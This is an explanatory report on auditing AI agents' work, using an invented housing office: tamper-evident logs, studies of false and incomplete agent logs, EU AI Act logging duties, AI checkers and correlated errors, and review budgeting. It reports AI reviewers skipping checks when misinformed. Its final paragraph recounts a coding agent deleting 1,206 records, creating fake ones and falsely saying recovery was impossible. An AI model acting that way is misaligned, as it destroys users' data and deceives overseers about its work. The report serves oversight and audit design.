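| 2. Wrote income of 1,040 | 7c1e and entry 2 | 03b9 |
| 3. Wrote payment of 708 | 03b9 and entry 3 | e25a |

When the agent finishes, someone outside the office stores a copy of the last fingerprint, e25a, as a checkpoint. An auditor can later recompute all three fingerprints in order and compare the last one with the checkpoint.

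If someone has since changed 1,040 to 1,400 in entry 2, its fingerprint will change from 03b9 to, say, 91d4. The fingerprint of entry 3 will change too, because it covers 91d4 instead of 03b9, so the last fingerprint won't match the checkpoint. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch. A log that the agent or its harness can edit is weak evidence unless someone else holds a checkpoint.

A matching chain therefore shows integrity, meaning that the log has not changed since the harness wrote it, but the log can still be false or incomplete. In the example, the original chain matches its checkpoint, but the tenant's income is wrong. If the agent also opened another tenant's file and the harness never logged it, the chain would still match because there would be no entry to hash.

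In a test, Dai and colleagues made a coding harness write false logs and protect each one with a hash chain. In 14 runs the log left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it contained a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

### Sixteen frameworks, one writer each

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly coding tools such as Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found no log that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no lasting audit log. The other three each had a log that kept its old entries, but only the harness wrote to it.

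An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed. People checked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not these. The study left out products whose code is not public, such as Claude Code. It assessed the frameworks as their developers released them, but an office could add its own outside log.

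Logs can be incomplete even when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model to send just one, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected some calls because it couldn't accept their arguments, and didn't log those either. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls the model had made.

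Leaving the rejected calls out of the log may often be harmless, since SWE-agent didn't carry them out, but it could mislead someone investigating a mistake. Suppose the housing agent tries to update a tenant's income and rent in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, and the agent then updates only the income. An officer checking why the rent is out of date would find no sign in the log that the agent had tried to change it.

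Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with an outside record and found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader, nearly all from one harness, SWE-agent. An office should therefore test the harness it plans to use, for example by running a few known cases and comparing the log with the database's history.

### Whether readers notice a false log

Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on 14 coding tasks to find out how much a reader can learn from a log. Eight tasks recreated faults from software in use, and six came from a public collection of software bugs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes.

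The logs were good evidence of what the agent had worked on. Three AI models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the logs, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But the models overrated their evidence. They had to cite passages from the log and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. They marked 87% to 96% of the passages, but the true share, measured by a fixed rule, was 41% to 69%.

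Dai and colleagues then altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log had been altered. Readers saw the altered copy and the original in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part. Three of them read each copy, and the majority verdict counted.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged by mistake | Missing entries noticed | Invented entries noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
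| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the false logs but also 42% of the clean ones, so most of its flags would be wrong when false logs are rare. Suppose the housing office has one log for each of its 20,000 cases, and 200 of those logs are false. At these rates, Gemini would flag 170 false logs and about 8,300 clean ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be right. Claude would flag 98 false logs and 990 clean ones, so about one flag in 11 would be right.

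The changes were deliberately subtle, so readers would probably notice cruder ones more often. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, and experienced auditors might do better.

Missing entries are a harder problem than a lack of skill, because an omission may leave nothing for a reader to notice. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, whether logs from the hash-chain test were faithful accounts. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the incomplete logs from the honest ones. Claude did flag all 14 logs with an invented sentence. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those, but this is little evidence that it could detect the inventions, since it had flagged just as many honest logs.

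### A second log outside the harness

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second log, or ledger, that the harness could not write to. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A fixed program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Events found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, while entries found only in the log had been invented or altered.

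The most convincing test used comparison rules that were fixed before three of the harnesses were run with GPT-5.5. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered logs (97%), including 29 of the 30 with a missing entry. It didn't wrongly flag any of the 84 unaltered logs as containing something that hadn't happened. It flagged some of them for missing tool calls, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out.

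Finding no false alarms in 84 logs is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the logs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, or about 700 false alarms among the housing office's 20,000 cases. In an earlier test on new logs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. Most of those flags had one harmless cause, and further exceptions to the rules reduced the number of false alarms to one. Dai and colleagues wrote some of these exceptions after reading the logs, so the later test with fixed rules matters more. An office that sets up a similar comparison should expect to spend time adjusting its rules.

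They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write 100 false entries that the comparison would miss. The original rules missed 35. A version with a one-line correction, finalized before the second batch of 50, caught every entry in that batch.

The ledger needs to cover the agent's actions as well as its messages. In 11 runs, the model received a false test result, so the record of its messages contained the same false result as the log. The record of programs included how each test had really ended, and checking against it caught all 11 cases with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The housing office could use the database's own change history in the same way, for example to check whether the agent actually saved an income of £1,900 when the log shows that it did.

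An office could still alter its own ledger. The model's supplier may also have copies of the messages, and the office can't change those copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An office that wants this protection should find out how long its supplier keeps the copies and whether it will release them in a dispute.

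Software should compare the log with the ledger. Giving AI readers the ledger along with the log hardly improved their success at naming faults, and the study did not test whether it helped them spot alterations. The software needed about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The ledger took up nearly three times as much storage as the logs it checked.

These results come from short coding tasks. A benefits agent that works through thousands of cases and waits days for documents would produce different logs, perhaps with different gaps. Even a perfect log would show only what the agent did, so an officer would still need the payslip to check whether the agent had misread the income on it.

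### Claims that records can settle

A manager at the housing office might tell the council that "an officer approves every rent change". A log can't confirm or refute this until someone decides what counts as approval and which changes the statement covers. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone examines the records:

| Element | The manager's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
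| Policy and version | Rent policy, version 2: before each change, an officer approves the case number and the new rent in the approval system |
| Actions and period | Every rent change the agent made in September 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The approval system's log, the database's change history and the harness's log |
| Decision rule | Each change in the database must match an earlier approval for the same case and amount |

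The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It covers one month and one version of the policy, and it leaves out rent changes that officers made themselves.

An auditor checking the claim that every rent change followed the policy can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one change broke the policy. It is supported if the records include every rent change and show that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

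A single unapproved rent change would contradict the manager's claim that every change was approved, but 500 approved changes don't support it unless the office knows there were no others.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent makes two approved changes. In the other, it also makes a third, unapproved change that never reaches its log. The log is identical in both, so someone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

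From this reasoning, Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

- **Coverage.** Independent evidence must rule out actions that the agent's log omits. The database's change history could provide it if every rent change has to pass through the database.
- **Authorization.** Independent records must show that a person approved the specific values. Suppose an officer approves a rent of £950 and the agent enters £995. The tenant's payment will be £45 too high, but if the approval reads only "rent change, case 8,350", nobody can show that the officer approved a different amount.
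- **Completeness beyond integrity.** The auditor must test whether the log is complete, even if its signatures and hash chain pass every check.

These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. They also rest on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, they assume that the independent writer records events accurately and that the agent's log never includes an action that didn't happen. The false logs in the study by Dai and colleagues violated the second assumption. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

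### A confirmation that was not an authorization

Zhao's main example, invented for teaching, is about a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its written policy covers external emails with attachments and requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. An authorization server, which the agent doesn't control, records each approval as a grant. The firm's mail gateway records each delivery.

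The agent's settings include an approval step, but this doesn't settle the claim because settings only show what should happen before an email goes out.

The agent's log entry for one email in March includes a grant. According to the authorization server's log, a user approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the attachment fingerprint it computed itself also matches. The three records were written separately and are consistent, so this email met the policy.

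Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, and the gateway recorded its delivery. But the authorization server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete, the email broke the policy and contradicts the firm's claim for the whole of March, even if every other email had proper approval.

The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it shows only that the interface logged an approval under the user's account, though the user may well have wanted to send the email. The IETF draft likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Even a valid grant of authorization wouldn't show whether the user had read the attachment or understood the risk.

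The housing office would have the same problem if officers approved rent changes in the agent's chat window. It could move approvals to a separate system and set the database to reject any rent change without a matching approval. This would stop unapproved changes instead of revealing them later. Zhao similarly advises that the firm's gateway check for a grant before delivering an email.

Officers wouldn't have to approve each change separately. The firm's policy lets one grant cover several documents for one recipient. Similarly, a housing officer could approve a landlord's list of 40 rent increases in one step, as long as the approval names each case and amount. This would mean fewer requests, though the officer would still have to read the list.

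### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, these include systems that assess whether a person qualifies for a public benefit and how much they receive. The housing office's agent would probably be high-risk if the office were in the EU. A tool that only translated applications, or only summarised documents for an officer who had to review the relevant information, could be exempt.

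The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, so it doesn't specifically require a benefits agent's log to include the source document, the model version or the approval.

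The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Its rule that two people must separately verify a result applies only to biometric identification, so one officer could oversee a benefits decision.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a benefits office. If a tenant appeals in late September against a payment from early March, an office that deletes its logs after exactly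 six months will no longer have the evidence.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

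An office may meet these duties and still be unable to settle a dispute. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records, written by whom, would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs don't even meet Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Such logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but not how people delegated or oversaw tasks. At the housing office, such a log would show an officer's approval but not whether she opened the payslip first. Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

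## Using a second AI system as a checker

Automated tests at the invented housing office can't find a misread payslip, such as the £1,400 income stored as £1,040, and officers don't have time to read every document. A second AI model, called an AI checker, could read them all, examine the agent's records and flag any that look wrong.

### What the checker sees

The errors a checker can find depend on what the office shows it:

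| The checker sees | What it can do about the £1,040 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | Confirm that a payment of £708 follows from it | Can't find a misread payslip |
| The record and the payslip | Notice that the payslip shows £1,400 | May accept the agent's figure because it looks reasonable |
| The payslip alone | Enter £1,400 itself, so that software can compare the two figures | Repeats the agent's work and may repeat its mistake |

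A checker that starts from the documents can also find missing records. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), which compiles tables of Antarctic Treaty documents, had AI readers list what the sources contained before seeing the tables. The initial audit found support for 390 of 400 sampled links between documents. The study also reviewed 117 proposed omissions and confirmed 98, which readers who saw only the existing links could not have found.

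### What happens to a flag

A useful flag gives the officer the field, the stored value, the value the checker read and the words on the payslip that support the checker's reading. If the flag says only "income looks suspicious", the officer has to investigate the record from the beginning.

The checker should also report the type and severity of each problem. In *RECLAIM* by Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, an AI auditor reviews each attempt and labels every violation it finds. Fixed code then applies the consequences. If the auditor reports a severe violation, such as a result copied from the paper instead of measured, the code sets the score to zero, whatever score the auditor gave. The auditor's file-writing tool also blocks it from overwriting the agent's files.

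The housing office could similarly have a program hold any payment with a severe flag until an officer has opened the payslip. The flag should go to the officer rather than the agent, which might change the record just to satisfy the checker. The checker shouldn't correct the record itself, because its correction would be another unverified record made by an AI.

Suppose the checker flags 80% of the 200 wrong records and 2% of the 19,800 correct ones. Officers then receive 556 flags, of which 160 are for wrong records. Reviewing all 556 takes about 56 hours.

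### How AI auditors compare with people

Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as their auditor. It read each run's logs and outputs, treated the agent's report as unverified, and could recompute results from saved files. Three people divided the 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the paper's result matched the human verdicts with an F1 score of 0.82.

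F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the runs the auditor accepted that the human graders also accepted. Recall is the share of the runs the human graders accepted that the auditor also accepted.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.82 could mean that precision and recall are both 82%, or that precision is 70% and recall is 99%. The difference matters because a false flag takes six minutes of an officer's time, while a missed error can cost a tenant her rent money.

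The F1 score also depends on whether it measures how well the auditor identifies acceptable runs or failed ones. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the human graders had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted about 60 of the same runs. The same verdicts would give an F1 of 0.96 for identifying failed runs. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, since only one person graded each run.

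F1 also falls when errors are rare. The housing checker that finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct records would have an F1 of 0.88 on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong records. At the office, where 1% of records are wrong, its F1 would be 0.42. An office should therefore ask a vendor for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

*Herculean* by Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) includes a task closer to bookkeeping. The task has 67 audit cases from 50 company filings to the SEC. In each case, an agent must find the value the company reported for an item and calculate what that value should be from related figures in the filing. Peng and colleagues tested 30 combinations of six models and five harnesses, and the best got both values right in only 54.73% of cases.

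Most failures were wrong calculations. In a simple harness, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wrong reported value in 2.5% of attempts but the wrong calculated value in 48%. This is another reason to have fixed code do the arithmetic. The filings came from a list of data-quality warnings, so they may be harder than typical ones, and newer models may do better.

Scores also varied with the harness, from 15.92% to 46.77% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the worst harness, 59% of the model's answers failed because they were missing or had an invalid format. A model's good score in one product is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in another.

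### When both systems make the same mistake

Adding a second checker helps most when it finds errors that the first one misses. Suppose an office's records contain 200 errors and two checkers each miss 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both checkers will miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 8 errors will get through on average. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker finds nothing new and 40 errors get through.

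Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they coincide), then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.39, the two checkers would both miss about 10%, or roughly 20 errors.

That is the average correlation Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A model made an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli measured how often each pair of models erred on the same items, then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine did:

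effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

This is the design effect from sampling, applied to judges instead of records. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

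Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 judges. People share errors too, though less often. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 5.8 judges on the same items.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 questions. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. These figures imply that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

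The housing agent and its checker could share errors in the same way. If the checker misread 60% of the payslips that the agent had misread, it would misread about 120 of the 200. Software that compares their figures would still flag some of these, because the two systems can misread a payslip differently. For example, the agent might store £1,040 and the checker £1,004. Hossain and colleagues' judges couldn't make different mistakes on the same question, because they had only two options, one of them wrong. The agent and checker are more likely to enter the same wrong figure when their mistakes have a common cause, such as a payslip that prints the year-to-date total in the largest type.

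### Choosing a different kind of checker

Evidence is mixed on whether buying the checker from another supplier reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The 21 combinations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's study, models from the same family were barely more alike than models from different families, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

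Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group scored higher, 71.3% against 68.0%. Making a group of judges more independent doesn't guarantee a better verdict if some of them are often wrong.

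The housing office could change the evidence as well as the model. A checker that reads the tenant's bank statement won't be misled by the payslip's layout, but the statement shows pay after tax, so the checker needs a way to convert the figure.

### How much an AI reviewer checks

A capable checker can also miss errors because it doesn't look up the source. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, an experiment with 540 AI sessions. One model drafted a brief containing nine figures from company filings, and Lijo put a wrong figure into some of the drafts. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the brief and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost.

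Looking up all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, while skipping the check meant an expected loss of 600 minutes times the chance of an error. The two are equal when the chance of an error is 27/600, or 4.5%.

In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. In 96% of these, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always checked every line. The reviewer mostly followed the arithmetic in its instructions, although a few lookups would have been worthwhile at the lower rates. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

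Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% was unverified and still checked nothing. Whenever the reviewer did look up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

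The housing office should word the checker's instructions carefully. If they say that the agent is wrong only 1% of the time and put a price on checking, the checker may skip most records. The reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts when Lijo told it nothing about the drafting model. The office could also make its harness require and log a lookup for every field, so that "checked" means the checker at least opened the payslip.

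The office has little reason to ask a model to economise. All the sessions in the experiment, including 24 that Lijo replaced, would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. At that price the office could check 20,000 records for about $330, though payslip images may cost more to process. The study was small and tested only one model, so another checker might respond differently to the same instructions.

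### Measuring a checker

Two AI systems that agree may both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show what share of errors the checker detects. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which used panels of models to look for contradictions in privacy policies, acknowledges that "agreement between two LLM panels is not accuracy". To measure the detection rate, the office needs records for which it already knows the right answer.

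The housing office can test the checker by planting errors, as it does to test its officers and software. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which then appeared twice in the brief, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Lijo had planned to compare these rates with the rate for natural errors, but the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. The office could make its test more realistic by planting copies of mistakes officers have already found in the agent's work.

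The office should also have officers label a random sample of flagged records and another of unflagged ones. Suppose the checker flags 600 records. Officers examine 200 of these and find 50 errors, which suggests 150 among all 600. They also examine 1,000 of the 19,400 unflagged records and find three errors, which suggests about 58 in total:

detection rate = 150 / (150 + 58) = 72%

That estimate is rough because the second sample contained only three errors. The unflagged records could plausibly contain from 12 to 170 errors, which puts the detection rate between 47% and 93%. Officers also miss errors, and any they overlook among the unflagged records make the checker look better than it is. The labelling would take 120 hours, but the office can reuse the labels to refine its estimate of the overall error rate.

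Officers shouldn't know which records the checker flagged, because they might look less carefully at the rest. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how AI systems retrieve old conversations, handled this well when it tested its automated grader. Two people marked a shuffled set of 125 answers without knowing why any answer was included. The set combined a random 100 of the 877 answers with all five that the grader couldn't resolve and 27 linked to borderline results, with some overlap. The two people agreed on 92.7% of the random sample where both gave a definite mark, so human labels need checking too.

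These measurements apply only to the checker that the office tested. Salunkhe and colleagues kept the auditor's model, scoring rules, instructions and verdict code the same for every grade they reported. An office whose supplier updates the model can't keep its checker the same, so it should run the old and new versions on the same labelled records before switching. It should add some recent records each time, because document layouts change and the supplier may have tuned the new version on the older records.

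The checker also needs a new test when the agent's model changes, even if the checker stays the same. If the office upgrades its agent to the model that the checker already uses, the agent may make fewer errors, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

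## Combining the checks and deciding where to spend effort

The invented housing office now has automated tests, reconciliation, an AI checker and its own officers, but its officers don't have time to check every record, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones they check. Other organisations may face the same shortage. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification will become the main limit on growth.

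### When a check pays for itself

Let c be the cost of checking a record, p the chance that the record is wrong, d the detection rate, and L the cost of an error that escapes. A check saves money only if the record is wrong and the officer notices, so it saves p × d × L on average. It pays for itself when that is more than c, which means:

p > c / (d × L)

Suppose a six-minute check costs the office £3 and a missed error costs £500 on average, including unrecovered money, staff time and the tenant's losses. If the check catches 63% of errors, the threshold is 3 / (0.63 × 500), or about 0.95%.

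At the office's error rate of 1%, checking a record is barely worthwhile, because it costs £3 and saves £3.15 on average. This result depends heavily on what the office counts as a cost. If it counted only one month's overpayment of £108, the break-even error rate would rise to 4.4% and officers would check very little.

### Rare but grave harm

The £500 is an average over errors of very different severity. Suppose the agent has cut a tenant's payment to zero and there is a 0.1% chance that this is a mistake. Using the £500 average, the office would not check the decision. But a tenant who wrongly loses her rent money could lose her home. If the office values that harm at £50,000, the threshold for checking falls to about 0.0095%, and the check is clearly worthwhile.

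Any price put on losing a home is debatable, and when the office skips a check to save £3, the tenant bears the risk. The office may therefore prefer a fixed rule that an officer checks every stopped payment, regardless of the formula's result.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use. The framework allows a separate limit on severe harm, which can apply to the chance of a specified event or to the average loss in the worst cases (conditional value at risk).

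For example, suppose two review plans each leave 56 errors that cost £28,000 in total. Every error costs £500 under the first plan, while under the second plan a single error costs £25,000 and the others cost about £55 each. The average loss across the costliest 20 of the 20,000 records is £500 under the first plan and about £1,300 under the second. A £1,000 limit on this average would rule out the second plan even though the totals are equal. Estimates of this average are unreliable when a test contains few severe cases, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit.

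### Following 200 errors through the checks

The office should run the checks that take the least effort first, so that officers don't spend time on errors that software can find. Suppose the automated tests find 60 of 200 errors, and reconciliation with the bank, the landlords' rent lists and the tax authority finds another 50 that the tests missed. If reconciliation alone would have found 65 errors, including 15 that the tests had already found, adding 60 and 65 would count those 15 twice.

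The remaining 90 errors are 0.45% of the records, so checking an average record is no longer worthwhile. But the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose 54 of them are among 2,000 high-risk records, such as those taken from photographed payslips or those showing large changes in income. Officers who check all 2,000 would find 34 of the 54 errors, or 63%.

| Check | Records covered | Errors present | Errors found | Errors left in all records |
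|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 20,000 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Reconciliation | 20,000 | 140 | 50 | 90 |
| Officers' review of high-risk records | 2,000 | 54 | 34 | 56 |

The 56 remaining errors are 0.28% of all records. If officers had checked every record without the other methods, they would have missed 74 errors and spent 2,000 hours. Reviewing the high-risk records takes 200 hours, but officers also need time to investigate items flagged by the tests and the reconciliation.

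The high-risk review costs £6,000 and prevents about £17,000 in losses. Extending it to the other 18,000 records would cost £54,000 and find about 23 of their 36 errors, which would save only about £11,300.

### Testing the assumptions

The office can't know that the other 18,000 records contain only 36 errors, so officers should check a random sample of them. If they check 475 and find no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate in this group is below 1%, allowing for the errors officers miss. That would mean fewer than 180 wrong records, but it wouldn't confirm that there are only 36.

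Officers have about a 55% chance of finding nothing in this sample. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 285 records. The sample costs £1,425 and on average finds less than one error, so it fails the cost rule. It is still useful because it can reveal a bad high-risk list or a new kind of error.

The combined result depends most on the high-risk list. If the list were no better than a random selection, it would contain only nine of the 90 errors, and officers would find about six, leaving 84. The review would cost £6,000 to prevent £3,000 in losses. To break even, the list must contain at least 20 of the 90 errors. An office that isn't sure its list will should try it on a few hundred records first.

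### Choosing what people review

Many offices would use the agent's stated confidence to choose records for review. Chatrath and colleagues tested this approach on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question and stated their confidence. The rule accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person:

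reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if its reliability was at least 76% with 95% confidence.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first half right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But for the models to qualify at the 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The published results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

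Both systems met the target, but Sonnet 5 was more reliable with less review, reaching 85.6% compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.4 with review. Both overshot the target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin when they chose the thresholds. A system that reuses a few confidence values also can't adjust its review share smoothly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and met the target only when people reviewed everything.

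Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would succeed 90% of the time, but no person reviewed the answers. When they assumed 80%, the review shares rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. A housing office that copied the 29.6% without measuring its own officers could therefore review far too little. It would also need a much higher target than 76%.

The researchers also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the system's confidence. This slightly reduced the average share of cases needing review, from 53.0% to 48.9%, because indeterminate answers were wrong more often. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The housing office should also consider the type of record as well as the agent's confidence. A photographed payslip may be worth checking even when the agent reports 99% confidence.

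### Adding a cheap screen

An AI checker could screen the 18,000 records that officers don't review. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a system that screens AI work in this way before a fuller review. If the 18,000 records contain 36 errors, and the checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, it would flag 388 records, including about 29 errors. A flagged record would have a 7.4% chance of being wrong, well above the 0.95% threshold. Officers would spend 39 hours on the flagged records and find about 18 errors, reducing the total number of errors left from 56 to 38.

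This is probably optimistic, since the checker may miss the same errors as the agent. Even with a detection rate of 40%, officers would find about nine errors, worth £4,500, for about £1,100 of their time. But if the false alarm rate were 10%, they would have to review about 1,800 records to find the same 18 errors, which would take 183 hours. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about regulators. When people have little time to review what an AI system flags, false alarms matter as much as how intensively the system looks for violations.

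### Finding the cause and the other errors

When officers find an error, they should look for its cause before they correct the record. Suppose nine of the 34 errors in the high-risk review come from one payroll company's payslips, where the agent stored taxable pay instead of gross pay. The office has 310 records from that company. Checking all of them would cost £930, which is worthwhile if at least three more are wrong. That seems likely, since officers have already found nine.

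The search should also cover earlier months, back to when the payslip layout or the agent's model last changed. Meanwhile, the office should stop the agent from processing that company's payslips, or the next batch will add errors.

Stopping the agent altogether can cause other problems. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer record current. After the company deletes the agent, a renewal system keeps using the record and sends quotes based on old information. If the housing office suspends its agent, someone else must update incomes before the next payment run.

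Fixing the cause may mean changing the agent's instructions or permissions as well as improving the checks. Data & Society (2026) studied the oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that people need to set an agent's limits beforehand, monitor it as it works and audit it afterwards, because each practice has weaknesses. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun the tests after a material change to the agent instead of relying on the old results.

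### Restoring records and correcting decisions

The office should restore individual fields rather than the whole file. If the agent misread payslips on 3 April and officers notice on 20 April, restoring the 2 April version would also erase every correct change made since. The office should instead correct the affected incomes, recalculate the payments, and keep the wrong values in the history, because a tenant may later need to show what the office stored.

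People shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang cited for the accounting procedure) recounts a Fortune report about a Replit coding agent that deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake ones. The agent then falsely told the user that the data could not be recovered. An office should keep backups that the agent can't change, and practise restoring from them.

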